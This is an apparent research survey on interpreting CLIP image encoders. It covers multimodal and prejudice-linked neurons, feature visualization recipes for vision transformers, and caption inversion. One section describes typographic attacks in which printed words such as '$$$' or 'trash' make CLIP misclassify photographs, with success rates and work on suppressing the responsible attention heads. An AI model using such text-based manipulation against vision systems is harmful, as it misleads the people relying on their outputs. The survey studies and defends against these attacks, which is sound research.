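Optimized images and top dataset examples both show what a neuron responds to most strongly. To study weaker responses, Goh and colleagues divided a neuron's range of activations into equal intervals and sampled a fixed number of images for each from data similar to CLIP's training set. Filling the extreme intervals required checking millions of images. A person then sorted the images into categories without seeing the activations.

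"Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks" reports that the Trump neuron is the only neuron for a particular person found in every CLIP model examined. The researchers labelled about 650 images for it, and over 90 percent of those with activations more than 30 standard deviations above zero were related to Trump. The neuron responds to photographs, caricatures and effigies of him and to "Make America Great Again" hats, and more weakly to close associates such as Mike Pence and Steve Bannon.

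The 90 percent figure is the share of very strong activations that come from pictures of Trump, not the share of Trump pictures that cause one. Even if only one Trump picture in ten did, the figure could still be 90 percent. A second test partly addresses how the feature responds to pictures of him. The team searched the web for photographs of various people speaking at a microphone and compared the typical activation for each person. Trump's was the highest, and the others' were higher the more closely people would associate them with him. The closeness of these associations was judged informally, but the pattern fits the idea of a topic feature.

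The Trump neuron's most negative values are also interpretable, occurring for rappers such as Eminem, the video game Fortnite, Martin Luther King Jr. and rainbow flags. Only four of the labelled images concerned black or gay rights, so the team collected 20 more from web searches without looking at their activations. These reliably gave values about 3 to 6 standard deviations below zero. The values were measured before the ReLU, so they show which features in earlier layers inhibit the neuron. The ReLU then sets negative values to zero, so the neuron's output is the same for a rainbow flag as for any other image that doesn't activate it.

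For the East Africa neuron, the same method showed that, across more than 400 labelled images, the strongest activations came from flags, country names, maps and other national associations such as phone companies. Medium activations mostly reflected ethnicity, with the neuron responding to people of African descent. Goh and colleagues suggest that a flag is strong but rare evidence of a region, while appearance is weak evidence that is present in almost every picture of a person. Because medium activations are far more common than strong ones, the neuron in everyday use responds mostly to people's appearance, but someone who saw only the optimized image or the top dataset examples would probably take it for a detector of national symbols.

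The neuron's name is also doubtful. The caption to these results describes a neuron that responds most strongly to the word "Ghana", the name of a West African country. RN50x4 has three Africa neurons, and the team admits that it lacked the cultural knowledge to tell how the other two differ beyond their country names and flags. The team estimates that about 4 percent of the model's region neurons concern Africa, which has about 15 percent of the world's population.

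The South Africa neuron gives the best example of researchers learning something new from an optimized image. One of its first images contained the word "Imbewu". They didn't recognize the word, but later found that it is the title of a South African television drama. Six letters are unlikely to spell a fitting title by chance, so the word almost certainly came from what CLIP had learned. This is a single anecdote, though, and Goh and colleagues don't report how many other optimized images contained legible words, or how many of those words fitted the neuron.

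### Concepts joined by a word

Many polysemantic neurons in CLIP respond to several concepts whose names look alike. One responds to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip, and another to actors and velociraptors. Goh and colleagues call these neurons conjoined because the concepts seem to overlap superficially in one facet, here the spelling, while their other facets are unrelated. Perhaps the model couldn't distinguish the words early in training and the association remained. The words may also still be hard to distinguish in some cases, such as in very large type, or sharing a neuron may save space.

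The team has not ruled out coincidence, which is a serious possibility when thousands of neurons each have several facets. One could test for it by checking whether names within polysemantic neurons are more similar than names from randomly paired neurons. The activation vectors of rendered words offer some indirect evidence against coincidence, because they mix spelling and meaning. The nearest neighbours of "France" include "French" and "Paris" but also "Francis", and those of "xbox" include "Nintendo" but also "Lightbox".

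Confusion through shared words also appears in ViT encoders. In *From What to How*, Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025) searched several of these encoders for features that contributed far more than expected to a match between an image and a class name. They found over 220 failure cases, some involving words with two meanings, such as "crane" for the bird and the machine, and others involving compound nouns, such as "Egyptian cat". The cause may be different from that of the confusion between "actor" and "velociraptor", because "crane" in a caption is ambiguous to human readers too.

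### Neurons that encode prejudice

Other neurons combine concepts that people associate through prejudice. OpenAI lists a Middle East neuron in RN50x4 that is associated with terrorism (1895), an immigration neuron that responds to Latin America (395), and one that responds both to dark-skinned people and to gorillas (1257). Goh and colleagues also compared rendered words. After they subtracted the average word, "Terrorist" and "Muslims" had a cosine similarity of 0.52, the highest for "Terrorist" with any word that doesn't contain "terror".

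A neuron of this kind need not lead to prejudiced output. For instance, the model has a neuron for hate speech and sexual content, which might help it match a hateful image with a caption that refutes it. Determining whether an association does harm requires tracing how the model uses it. Goh and colleagues traced the neurons behind emotion words and found associations that do affect which captions the model prefers. A neuron for LGBT symbols supports captions about feeling "accepted", one for overweight people supports "confident", and one for Asian culture supports "pressured".

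### From neurons to the model's output

A neuron can be easy to interpret and still have little effect on the output. One test is how well a classifier works with very few neurons. Goh and colleagues trained a sparse linear classifier for ImageNet's 1,000 classes on the activations of CLIP's neurons, with a penalty that left only about three neurons per class. The sparse classifier has roughly 3,000 weights, while a full classifier on RN50x4's last layer has 2.56 million. The correct class was among its top five guesses for 56.4 percent of images, compared with 0.5 percent for random guessing.

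The weights are also easy to interpret. One neuron for birds supports the classes bald eagle, magpie and albatross, and another for string instruments supports violin and banjo. Much of this roughly follows ImageNet's hierarchy of categories, which CLIP was not given in training. However, the classifier learned which neurons to use from ImageNet's labels. Its weights show that a few neurons carry a lot of information about a class, but CLIP may use many more when it matches images with captions.

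The analysis of emotions comes closer to that matching, because it starts from the text encoder. For captions such as "I am feeling jealous", Goh and colleagues calculated how much each neuron supports the match and then looked for the few neurons that best distinguish one emotion from the others. CLIP has a few dozen emotion neurons, far fewer than English has words for emotions, and it seems to represent the rest as combinations:

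- jealous = success + grumpy
- bored = relaxed + grumpy
- intimate = soft smile + heart − sick
- surprised = celebration + shock

Objects can also contribute, as lightning does to "powerful". When the team compressed all the emotion words to two factors, the factors roughly matched pleasantness and arousal, the two axes psychologists commonly use. The equations look tidier than the raw results because the team removed neurons for letter pairs by hand. The team's blank-image test checked only the top neuron in each equation.

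### Studies by other teams

Almost all of this evidence comes from one team, which chose the examples and labelled the images itself. Later studies support some of its findings. In RN50, the newer labelling method in *LLM-assisted Concept Discovery* used the label "text" only about 50 times, compared with 168 for MILAN, and gave more specific concepts. This fits the claim that many text-sensitive neurons respond to a meaning.

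*Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* measured what the last layer contributes to CLIP's output. In the larger RN50x16, each of the 3,072 neurons reaches the embedding through 48 attention heads, giving about 147,000 neuron-head pairs. Keeping a fixed 20 percent of these pairs and replacing the rest with their averages lowered ImageNet accuracy by only about 5 percentage points. Accuracy was nearly 38 points lower when keeping the top 10 percent of whole neurons than when keeping the top 10 percent of pairs. This suggests that CLIP relies on a large share of its neurons but uses each through relatively few heads.

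The neuron-head pairs also divide a neuron's concept into narrower ones. Neuron 624 responds to butterflies in general, and its contribution through one head is greatest for clothing with butterflies on it. The study found several such sub-concepts in all six neurons inspected, but the six came from 30 neurons that already matched an English word well. Many pairs are still polysemantic, so splitting a neuron by heads doesn't fully separate its unrelated subjects.

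Colour allows a cleaner test of multimodality because researchers can vary a word, the colour of its letters and the background independently. In *Color in Visual-Language Models*, Arias, Baldrich and Vanrell (2025) varied all three across 495,000 images of colour names and classified the neurons of a ResNet-type CLIP encoder by their responses. Neurons that responded to one specific colour word were more common in deeper layers. Some neurons responded to a colour as a background, as the colour of the letters and as a written word, which makes them multimodal in Goh's sense.

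These neurons were unexpectedly in shallower layers. Arias and colleagues attribute this to colour being a simple property, but that doesn't explain the response to words, since a neuron in an early layer receives input from only a small part of the image, which may not contain a whole word. They also found somewhat fewer colour-selective neurons than is usual in object classifiers, and suggest that learning to recognise text displaced some that had formed during earlier training on ImageNet. This cannot be true of OpenAI's models, which were trained from scratch on images and captions.

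### Misclassification by written labels

If a neuron responds to both an object and its name, writing the name on something else should make CLIP classify it as that object. Alec Radford proposed this experiment after the team noticed that CLIP was using text in images to classify them. Goh and colleagues first stuck handwritten labels on household objects, which often changed the classification. They then measured the effect by printing a text eight times across each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs and counting how often the classifier's top prediction changed to the target class.

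| Printed text | Target class | Pixels changed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| trash | waste container | 7.59% | 95.4% |
| shark | great white shark | 8.33% | 62.2% |
| meow | Siamese cat | 8.44% | 46.5% |
| $$$ | piggy bank | 6.99% | 36.4% |

The last row is the most informative about neurons. Neuron 1330 responds to piggy banks and also to words and symbols for money, and the team chose the text "$$$" after looking at such responses. Describing one neuron thus led to a correct prediction about the whole model, even though the text doesn't name the target class. The evidence is indirect, because printing dollar signs on a photograph affects many other neurons too. The success rates are also higher than expected for an arbitrary word, since the team searched for texts that worked well.

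A version of the Stroop test gives a more systematic measure. In the original test, people name the colour of the letters in a word such as "green" printed in red, and the written word slows them down. Arias and colleagues gave CLIP the same task with words on a white background. CLIP classified 81 percent of the images by the written colour and 17 percent by the colour of the letters. With coloured backgrounds, it classified 60 percent by the written word, 38 percent by the background and 2 percent by the letters. Rewording the caption to refer to the letters or the background made little difference.

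Written labels still mislead newer models. *Not What You Asked For* (2026) reports that SCAM, the largest collection of real photographs with misleading labels, lowered the accuracy of 99 vision-language models by 26 percent on average. Such attacks also work on ViT encoders, where researchers have traced the effect to particular attention heads. Goh and colleagues' claim that the attacks work only on models with multimodal neurons may therefore be too narrow.

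In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) printed wrong class names on photographs and trained linear probes on the class token after each layer of OpenCLIP's ViT encoders. Information about the object built up gradually through the layers, while information about the written word appeared abruptly in the second half, just after a few heads that focus on text. Switching off at most about 10 percent of the heads raised accuracy on images with wrong names printed on them by up to 22 percent and lowered it on ordinary images by less than 1 percent. When the researchers changed how much these heads attended to the image patches, the written word's influence rose and fell accordingly, which is good evidence that the heads cause it.

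In *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) found the text-reading heads in five ViT encoders without class labels. They broke each head's output into simpler features and looked at the images that activated each feature. In some heads, the images for most features looked alike, while in others they had little in common except similar written text. Redirecting the text-reading heads' attention away from the image patches improved accuracy on mislabelled images by up to 46.9 percent and reduced accuracy on ordinary images by at most 1 percent.

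In these encoders, written words and objects reach the class token partly by separate routes. A multimodal neuron could still combine the two later, but the fact that written labels can make an encoder misclassify images is not enough to show that it has such a neuron.

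## Visualizing neurons in a ViT CLIP encoder

In vision transformers, activation maximization with the usual regularization techniques tends to produce images that strongly activate the neuron but show nothing recognizable. A 2022 method produces much better images for single neurons in ViT encoders, including CLIP's, but it relies on heavy random noise, and other researchers have questioned what the noise does.

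### Early reports of failure

Goh and colleagues had trouble with feature visualization on the largest CLIP models, which they don't name, and could not explain why. They more likely meant the larger ResNets, RN50x16 and RN50x64, than vision transformers. They describe CLIP's image side simply as a ResNet and call RN50x4 mid-sized, which fits its place in the middle of the five ResNets. OpenAI's announcement also presents the study as a continuation of work on convolutional networks. If they meant ResNets, their trouble is not evidence about ViT encoders, but it suggests that optimized images can get worse as an encoder grows even if its design stays the same. A fair comparison of ResNets and ViTs therefore needs encoders of similar size.

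In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested how well people can predict a neuron's responses from optimized images or dataset examples. Their nine models included a ViT-B trained on ImageNet and a CLIP ViT-B from OpenCLIP. They found that optimization settings tuned for GoogLeNet did not carry over to other networks, and the best settings could differ even between two neurons in the same layer. They therefore ran each optimization for at least 2,500 steps, until the gradient stopped shrinking, and tuned the weight of the diversity term separately for each neuron. This produced images for the seven convolutional models. The existing method did not produce visually coherent images for feed-forward neurons in ViTs, so they left both ViTs out of the optimized-image part of the test.

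They don't report how far they adjusted the settings for the ViTs. Their experience shows that the standard method doesn't work on ViTs without changes, but other settings might still work.

### How to recognize a failed image

A visualization can fail even when the activation rises as it should. Typically, the failed image turns into fine speckle or a small repeated motif. Ghiasi and colleagues found that high-frequency patterns and adversarial behaviour dominated the images they made for parts of the attention layers, and that the images for early layers looked much like those for deep ones. When their method worked, the images progressed from edges and textures in early layers to parts of objects and then whole objects, so the lack of this progression is a warning sign.

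Comparing the optimized image's activation with that of the best dataset example helps diagnose a poor visualization. For the convolutional models, Zimmermann and colleagues required every optimized image to activate the neuron at least as strongly as the strongest natural image. If an image falls short, the optimization probably stopped too early or used a poor step size. If it meets the threshold but shows nothing recognizable, the optimization worked, and the problem is that the neuron also responds to patterns unlike any photograph.

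A visualization that shows texture has not necessarily failed. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) optimized images for the early layers of a ViT-B/16 classifier and got periodic dots, lines and stripes in the first two layers. Neurons at that depth may well respond to texture, as they do in convolutional networks. The same stripes for a neuron in layer 10 would be suspicious, especially if its dataset examples all show one kind of object.

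Repetition is also ambiguous, because an objective that sums over positions rewards copies of a motif in any network. A ViT encoder also applies the same linear map to every patch, so a tile that activates the neuron in one patch will often activate it in many others. A pattern that repeats exactly every 16 or 32 pixels, matching the patch size, is therefore more likely to be an artifact than several recognizable objects at irregular distances.

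### A recipe for the feed-forward layer

Ghiasi and colleagues got legible images by choosing a different target and strengthening the augmentations. They worked mostly with ViT-B/16, which divides an image of 224 by 224 pixels into 196 patches. The target is one of the 3,072 coordinates of a block's feed-forward layer, taken after the nonlinearity, a function called GELU. Let $h_{l,p,i}(x)$ be coordinate $i$ at patch $p$ in block $l$. The quantity to maximize is

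$$a_{l,i}(x)=\sum_{p=1}^{196} h_{l,p,i}(x)$$

which is the counterpart of summing a ResNet channel over its grid.

In a ResNet it is safer to optimize the value before the ReLU, and something similar holds for the GELU in a ViT. GELU multiplies its input $z$ by the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. Unlike a ReLU, it passes some gradient when $z$ is negative, so the search doesn't stall completely. But below about $-0.75$ the slope is slightly negative, so gradient ascent on the output pushes $z$ further down. This effect is weak because the slope never falls below about $-0.13$, while for positive inputs it is at least one half. Patches where the neuron is already active will therefore usually outweigh the others. If an optimization doesn't start, switching to the value before the GELU is easy to try.

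The procedure starts from random noise. At every step, it makes eight copies of the current image and gives each its own random shift, colour change and noise, in that order. It adds up the neuron's activation on the eight copies, subtracts a total variation penalty, and computes how each pixel of the current image affects the result.

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Optimizer | Adam, with $\beta$ = (0.5, 0.99) |
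| Steps | 400 |
| Learning rate | 0.1, falling to 0 along a cosine curve |
| Copies per step | 8 |
| Shift | Up to 32 pixels in each direction |
| Contrast | Multiplied by a random factor from 0.37 to 2.72 |
| Colour | Random offset from −1 to 1 for each colour channel |
| Added noise | Standard deviation 0.5, falling linearly to 0 |
| Smoothness weight $\lambda$ | 0.00005 |

The published description of the recipe has a few inconsistencies and gaps that matter for reproducing it. Ghiasi and colleagues write that they penalize total variation, but their printed objective adds it. Since they maximize the objective, this would reward noise, so the term needs a minus sign. The plus sign is presumably a slip, perhaps carried over from code that minimizes the negative activation. They call the noise step Gaussian smoothing, but their formula adds an independent random number to every pixel and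 doesn't blur the image. The main text gives this noise a standard deviation of 1, while the appendix gives the decreasing schedule in the table, which is more specific and so probably what they used. They also don't say whether total variation is a sum or an average over pixels, which affects the right value of $\lambda$.

The shifts are larger than in the 2017 recipe for GoogLeNet, and they suit a network that works on patches. A tile that depends on exact alignment with 16-pixel patches stays aligned only if the shift is a multiple of 16 both horizontally and vertically. With whole-pixel shifts of up to 32 in each direction, about one shift in 170 meets this condition. Shifts of one or two pixels would also usually break the alignment, but would leave most of each tile inside its own patch.

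Generating one image takes at most 90 seconds on an RTX 2080 Ti, a consumer graphics card. ViT-B/16 has 36,864 feed-forward neurons, so generating one image for each would take at most about 920 hours on one card. A small group with several cards could manage this, and the total is comparable to OpenAI's estimate of hundreds of GPU hours for a systematic set of images.

### Which block to choose

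The last convolutional layer is a natural choice for visualization in a ResNet encoder, but the last block of a ViT encoder is not. CLIP computes the embedding from the class token alone, and the feed-forward layer processes each token's vector separately. A neuron's activations at the patches in the last block therefore have no effect on the output. Visualizing a neuron in that block would require maximizing its activation at the class token instead of the sum of its activations at the patches.

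Experiments by Ghiasi and colleagues on a ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet give another reason to avoid the last block. After that block, every patch carries much the same information about the whole image. When they applied the final classifier, which was trained on the class token, to individual patches, its average accuracy was 75.75 percent, compared with 84.20 percent in normal use. A neuron that responded to shopping carts was also active almost evenly across the picture. In another experiment, they kept the class token separate from the patches until the last block, and accuracy fell only to 78.61 percent. In this network, the patches therefore contain most of the information needed for classification before the last block, so summing over them is reasonable.

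The class token may matter more in CLIP. In the OpenCLIP encoders that Hufe and colleagues probed, information about the object built up in the class token gradually, over many layers. A neuron that activates mainly at the class token could give a poor image under the summed objective, even in a middle block.

### Morbidity, music and repetition

Ghiasi and colleagues used this recipe to generate images for the ViT-B/16 and ViT-B/32 CLIP encoders. They placed each optimized image beside the ImageNet photographs that most strongly activate the same neuron, and discussed five neurons in detail.

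| Suggested concept | Block | Optimized image | Strongest ImageNet examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morbidity | 10 | Skulls and tombstones | Bloody weapons, zombies, skeletons |
| Music | 10 | A disco ball | Boomboxes, speakers, a record player, a performer |
| Sequence | 5 | Sharp boundaries | Airport pictures side by side, an iPod taken apart |
| View from above | | A scene from a raised viewpoint | Scenes from raised viewpoints |
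| Repetition | | A crowd of people | Many copies of various objects |

The morbidity and music neurons resemble the topic-like neurons in RN50x4. The music neuron responds to both a boombox and a disco ball, which look very different, so its response depends on something closer to meaning than to appearance. Ghiasi and colleagues connect the other three neurons to kinds of words found in captions: "before and after" or "step-by-step" for the sequence neuron, the preposition "from above", and adjectives for a large number of the same thing. They saw no such neurons in ViTs trained only to classify images, and attribute the difference to training with captions.

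These interpretations are plausible but mostly untested. The link between the sequence neuron and the phrase "before and after" is a guess from a few pictures, and they fit a simpler description about as well, such as a neuron for straight borders between dissimilar areas. The neuron is in block 5, less than halfway through the encoder, which makes the simpler description rather more likely. Ghiasi and colleagues don't test the neurons on drawings or rendered words, so their examples are evidence of broad concepts in a ViT encoder but not of multimodal neurons in the full sense. Rendering the words "death" and "funeral" as images would be an easy test of the morbidity neuron.

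The optimized image for the repetition neuron is misleading on its own. It shows a crowd, but the dataset examples show that the neuron also responds to many copies of other things. The disco ball image is similarly misleading because it does not show the neuron's connection to recording equipment. Gradient ascent seems to produce one strong instance of a broad concept, much as it does for a ResNet neuron with several facets.

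It is also unclear how typical the five neurons are. The appendix has pages of further images for both CLIP encoders, but Ghiasi and colleagues don't count how many are legible or how many match the dataset examples. They therefore give no figure to compare with Goh and colleagues' estimate of the share of interpretable neurons in a CLIP ResNet.

For ordinary classifiers, they found that images optimized from ViTs consistently had better backgrounds than those from convolutional networks, which suggested that ViTs make more use of the background. To test this, they covered the main object in ImageNet photographs. Four ViTs still had the right class among their top five guesses in 28 to 34 percent of cases, compared with 16 to 20 percent for four convolutional networks. The rectangles that hid the objects also hid some background, and the models differ in more than their design, but the result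 agrees with what the optimized images had suggested. This is good evidence that the images reflect something real about these networks, though none of the eight was a CLIP encoder.

### Keys, queries and values

The same method failed on the attention layers. In attention, each patch vector is mapped to a query, a key and a value. The product of one patch's query and another patch's key determines how much of the second patch's value the first one takes. Ghiasi and colleagues optimized images for single coordinates of queries, keys and values, and got the high-frequency patterns described above. Images optimized for the inputs of attention layers were roughly meaningful in early blocks but became uninterpretable in deeper ones.

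They attribute this to crowding. These vectors have only 768 coordinates, but the network has to represent far more features than that, so each coordinate helps represent many of them. The feed-forward layer has four times as many coordinates, so it can keep features further apart. They liken the crowded coordinates to Goh's multimodal neurons, but coordinates that mix unrelated concepts are better called polysemantic.

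There is another possible explanation, which has nothing to do with width. Attention uses a query $q$ and a key $k$ only through their product, and for any rotation $R$

$$(Rq)^{\top}(Rk)=q^{\top}k$$

Rotating all the queries and keys of an attention head in the same way would change what each coordinate represents but not how the model behaves. The same holds for the values, because the linear map that follows can undo the rotation. There is therefore little reason to expect a single query, key or value coordinate to stand for anything, as with the coordinates of CLIP's embedding. In the feed-forward layers, however, the GELU acts on each coordinate separately, so a rotation before it would change the result.

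Both explanations fit the main result. Crowding accounts better for the roughly meaningful images in early blocks, where the network has fewer distinct features to store. The rotation argument predicts poor images at every depth, which is what Ghiasi and colleagues describe for keys, queries and values. Training ViTs whose feed-forward layers have only 768 coordinates could distinguish the two explanations. If crowding is the cause, the optimized images from those layers should be about as bad as those for keys. Under either explanation, it makes sense to start with the feed-forward layer, after its expansion.

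### The objection to the added noise

Zimmermann and colleagues followed this recipe's advice about the feed-forward layer. They accept that its images seem intelligible, but they object to the noise. In their view, noise on this scale amounts to a random search for an image that activates the neuron. They also report that removing or weakening the noise makes the images unintelligible again, but they give this result in one sentence, without stating the noise levels or how many neurons they tested.

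Taken literally, the description is hard to believe, because a search without gradients would be very unlikely to turn noise into a skull with only 3,200 noisy copies to evaluate. The image has 150,528 pixel values, so a small step in a random direction typically changes the activation by about 1/390 as much as a step of the same length along the gradient, and half of all random steps lower it.

There is a real connection, however. Adding noise and averaging over the copies means climbing a smoothed version of the activation,

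$$\bar a_\sigma(x)=\mathbb{E}\big[a(x+\sigma\epsilon)\big]$$

where $\epsilon$ holds an independent standard normal number for every pixel, $\sigma$ is the size of the noise and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all possible noise. One can write the gradient of this function in two ways:

$$\nabla\bar a_\sigma(x)=\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla a(x+\sigma\epsilon)\big]=\frac{1}{\sigma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\epsilon\,a(x+\sigma\epsilon)\big]$$

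The recipe estimates the middle expression, the average gradient over noisy copies. The expression on the right does not use the network's gradient and describes a kind of random search, which tries many noise patterns and moves towards those that gave a high activation. Both methods try to increase the same smoothed function, but the recipe does so far more efficiently. "Random search" is therefore a poor name for the recipe, but it is fair to ask whether the smoothed function still reflects the neuron's behavior.

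The smoothing is heavy. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 moves a copy about half as far from the original as a black image is from a white one. A picture can score well only if the activation stays high, on average, across its noisy copies. Patterns that depend on precise pixel values lose their effect, which is presumably why the speckle disappears.

Consistent with this account, Zimmermann and colleagues also found that people did significantly better with optimized images from a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples than with those from an ordinary ResNet-50. Such training also makes a network less sensitive to small, precise patterns, but it changes the network, whereas the noise changes only the objective. If robustness improves the images in both cases, the noise is the same general type of remedy as random shifts. Ordinary recipes for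 GoogLeNet also produce illegible images if all their remedies are removed.

The agreement between optimized images and dataset examples is also evidence that the optimization finds what a neuron responds to. Ghiasi and colleagues found the photographs of zombies and skeletons without using the optimized image of skulls, and a procedure unrelated to the neuron's responses would be unlikely to produce the same subject. But they chose which pairs to discuss, so the strength of this evidence depends on what share of neurons show such agreement, which is unknown.

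A more serious doubt is that, because of the schedule, a finished image might activate the neuron less than a good photograph does. The noise falls linearly and the learning rate falls along a cosine curve, so the two are high at the same time. Adding up the learning rates gives an estimate of when the image takes shape. About 82 percent of the total falls in the first 200 steps, while the noise is above 0.25, and only 2.5 percent in the last 100. The procedure therefore forms most of the image on very noisy copies and has little chance to correct it on clean ones. Ghiasi and colleagues report no activation values, so anyone relying on an image would need to compute them first.

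A proper ablation would settle most of this. It would run the recipe on randomly chosen neurons from several blocks with noise of 0, 0.1, 0.25, 0.5 and 1, using several random starts per neuron and keeping everything else fixed. Each result would be scored by its activation on the clean image relative to the best dataset example. People who don't know the noise level would then try to pick out photographs that activate the neuron. A gradient-free search with the same number of trials would test whether the recipe is literally random search. If the noise merely smooths the objective, different starts should lead to the same subject and the gradient-free search should fail. Another useful test would replace the noise with a Fourier parametrization. If the images stay legible, the noise is one of several adequate remedies and the objection is much weaker.

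### Later attempts on ViT encoders

Zhu and Cangelosi ran an experiment similar to the last one, but on a ViT-B/16 classifier rather than CLIP. They optimized Fourier coefficients for 1,000 steps with ordinary random transformations such as shifts, scaling and rotation, and list no added noise. The images for the output neurons were recognizable: red and black spots for the ladybug, orange and black wings for the monarch butterfly, and clusters of yellow and green for the pineapple. They were more diffuse than the images from three convolutional networks and lacked clear boundaries. Feature visualization of a vision transformer can therefore sometimes produce legible images without heavy noise.

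Output neurons are unusually easy targets, however, because training ties each one to a named category, and anyone judging the image already knows what it should show. CLIP's image encoder has no output neurons tied to named categories. For neurons inside the network, Zhu and Cangelosi show only the first five blocks, and they used coordinates of the 768-number patch vectors rather than neurons in the wider feed-forward layer. They describe the images from the fifth block as complex and globally organized, but don't name a subject in any of them. This evidence doesn't establish how well plain Fourier optimization works on a feed-forward neuron deep inside a CLIP encoder.

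The 2022 method is easy to try on larger encoders. *CLIP-ViT-Visualization* (zer0int, 2024) adapts the code of Ghiasi and colleagues to OpenAI's CLIP models, with some speed improvements and a later script for reproducible results. zer0int mentions neurons whose visualizations show a cat or a rose, and warns that others produce explicit or violent images because of CLIP's training data. These examples suggest that the method produces at least some recognizable images, but zer0int doesn't measure how often it works, or whether it works as well on ViT-L/14 as on the smaller encoders.

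The ViT-B/16 settings are a reasonable start for ViT-L/14, but they are probably not the best ones, since Zimmermann and colleagues had little success carrying settings over from one network to another.

At least one legible image from this encoder exists. In *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots* (2024), an image optimized on the unaltered ViT-L/14 clearly showed an assault rifle, but its target was a direction computed from the average activations on rifle pictures, not a single neuron. The researchers therefore chose the concept before they made the image, whereas someone visualizing an unknown neuron has to infer the concept from the image and dataset examples.

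## Changing how the image is built: several resolutions, fixed spectra and learned priors

Many of the clearest pictures from ViT encoders, like the assault rifle from ViT-L/14, have a target that the researchers chose in advance. A common choice is the encoder's final output. Embedding inversion optimizes an image $x$ until its embedding $f(x)$ points in nearly the same direction as a given vector $u$, which usually comes from a caption:

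$$x^{*}=\arg\max_{x}\;\cos\big(f(x),u\big)$$

The gradient ascent works as it does for a single neuron, but the task is probably easier. If the cosine similarity with the caption's embedding reaches 0.9, all directions orthogonal to that embedding together contribute at most 0.44 to an image embedding of length one. A neuron's activation sets no such limit, so it can rise while the image also activates thousands of unrelated neurons. CLIP's loss directly trains image embeddings to match their captions, but it has no term that gives an inner neuron a meaning. People judging an inverted image also know what it should show. A legible inversion therefore shows that gradients from the encoder can produce a recognizable picture, but not that they will do so for a neuron in block 10.

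A close match in cosine similarity doesn't guarantee that the image contains anything a person would recognize, either. Fort and Whitaker (2025) note in *Direct Ascent Synthesis* that direct optimization often reaches a nearly perfect match with an image that looks like noise. For comparison, Lin and colleagues used ViT-B/32 to measure the similarity between web images and their own captions and found an average of only 0.336. In *On the Separation of Human and AI-Generated Images in CLIP Embedding Space*, Asperti (2026) made almost invisible changes to AI-generated paintings. In four examples, no pixel value changed by more than 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, yet the unit-length ViT-L/14@336px embeddings moved by 0.21 to 0.47 along the two main directions in which the paintings varied.

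### Raising the resolution step by step

Kazemi, Chegini and colleagues (2024), in *What do we learn from inverting CLIP models?*, inverted captions by optimizing an image whose resolution increased in stages. It started as random noise at 64 by 64 pixels, grew to 128 at step 900 and 224 at step 1,800, and was finished after 3,400 steps. Most of the published images come from OpenAI's ViT-B/16, which takes an input of 224 pixels, so the procedure presumably enlarges the smaller images first. At the lowest resolution, each 16-pixel patch would then depend on about 21 pixels of the small image, or 63 numbers instead of 768. This rules out fine speckle at that stage, so the composition has to form from large shapes, and the later stages add detail.

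The rest of the recipe is familiar, with Adam running at a learning rate of 0.1 on a batch of copies. Each copy gets its own random rotation of up to 30 degrees, shift of up to 10 percent, rescaling by a factor of 0.7 to 1.2 and colour changes, plus added noise half of the time. The objective includes penalties on total variation and the sum of absolute pixel values, but the printed formula adds them where it should subtract them, as in the recipe for the feed-forward layer.

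The images often match their prompts well. The prompt about a panda as a mad scientist mixing sparkling chemicals produced that scene, and "Hugh Jackman" produced a recognizable portrait. These matches show little more than that the encoder can recognize the subjects named in the prompts. Details that the prompts didn't mention are more informative. "An interested person" produced a figure with enlarged ears, and a person jumping in a park came out blurred, as in a photograph of fast motion. A prompt about a big dog chasing a small kitten produced a big kitten chasing a small dog, which agrees with other evidence that CLIP treats a caption partly as an unordered set of words.

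Sexual imagery also appeared without a request, even for "A beautiful landscape". Kazemi and colleagues made 100 images for each of nine celebrity names and counted how many the safety checker of the image generator Stable Diffusion flagged. They repeated this with three ViT-B/16 encoders that differ in their training data. The averages per name are:

| Encoder's training data | Five actresses and singers | Four actors |
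|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's private set | 66.2 | 14.0 |
| LAION-2B | 17.2 | 10.5 |
| LAION-400M | 36.8 | 11.0 |

All three rows use the same recipe and architecture, so the differences must come from what each encoder learned. The absolute numbers are less certain because the safety checker also compares CLIP embeddings, and an image optimized against one CLIP encoder may trigger a checker that uses another without showing anything explicit. The landscape case hints at such a mismatch. The words closest to the caption's vector were harmless ("scenic", "mountains"), but those closest to the finished image's vector included many obscenities.

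The same caution applies to the results on gender. For "A successful student in university", a second CLIP encoder, ViT-B/32, classified 98 of 100 inverted images as showing a man. It classified all the images for a nurse, a kindergarten teacher and a midwife as showing women. Gradient ascent exaggerates such biases because it moves towards whatever scores highest. If male students matched the caption only slightly better than female ones, nearly every run could still end with a man. The 98 percent is therefore evidence of the bias's direction but not its size. Kazemi and colleagues also warn that behaviour found by using CLIP as a generator may not appear in ordinary use.

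Inversion also worked on a ResNet encoder. OpenAI's RN50, trained on 400 million image-text pairs, produced much better images than versions of the same network trained on 12 or 15 million. The evidence is a set of example pictures, and the three training sets differ in content as well as size. Still, anyone comparing a ResNet with a ViT should check that both were trained on a similar amount of data.

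### Direct Ascent Synthesis

Fort and Whitaker optimize all resolutions at once. Their image is a sum of layers, from a single coloured square to a full grid of 224 by 224 pixels:

$$x=\tfrac12+\tfrac12\tanh\Big(\sum_{r}\mathrm{resize}_{224}(P_r)\Big)$$

Here $P_r$ is a layer of $r\times r$ pixels in three colours, which the resizing step enlarges to the full size. Tanh maps any number to between −1 and 1, so the finished pixel values lie between 0 and 1. The notation suggests a layer for every size from 1 to 224, which would make 11.3 million adjustable numbers, about 75 times as many as the image has pixel values.

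The surplus doesn't restrict the image in any way, since the largest layer alone could produce any picture, including the noisy ones. It changes the path of the search instead. Let $U_r$ be the linear operation that enlarges layer $r$, and let $g$ be the gradient with respect to the summed layers. A step of plain gradient ascent with step size $\eta$ changes $P_r$ by $\eta\,U_r^{\top}g$, so the sum changes by

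$$\eta\sum_r U_rU_r^{\top}g$$

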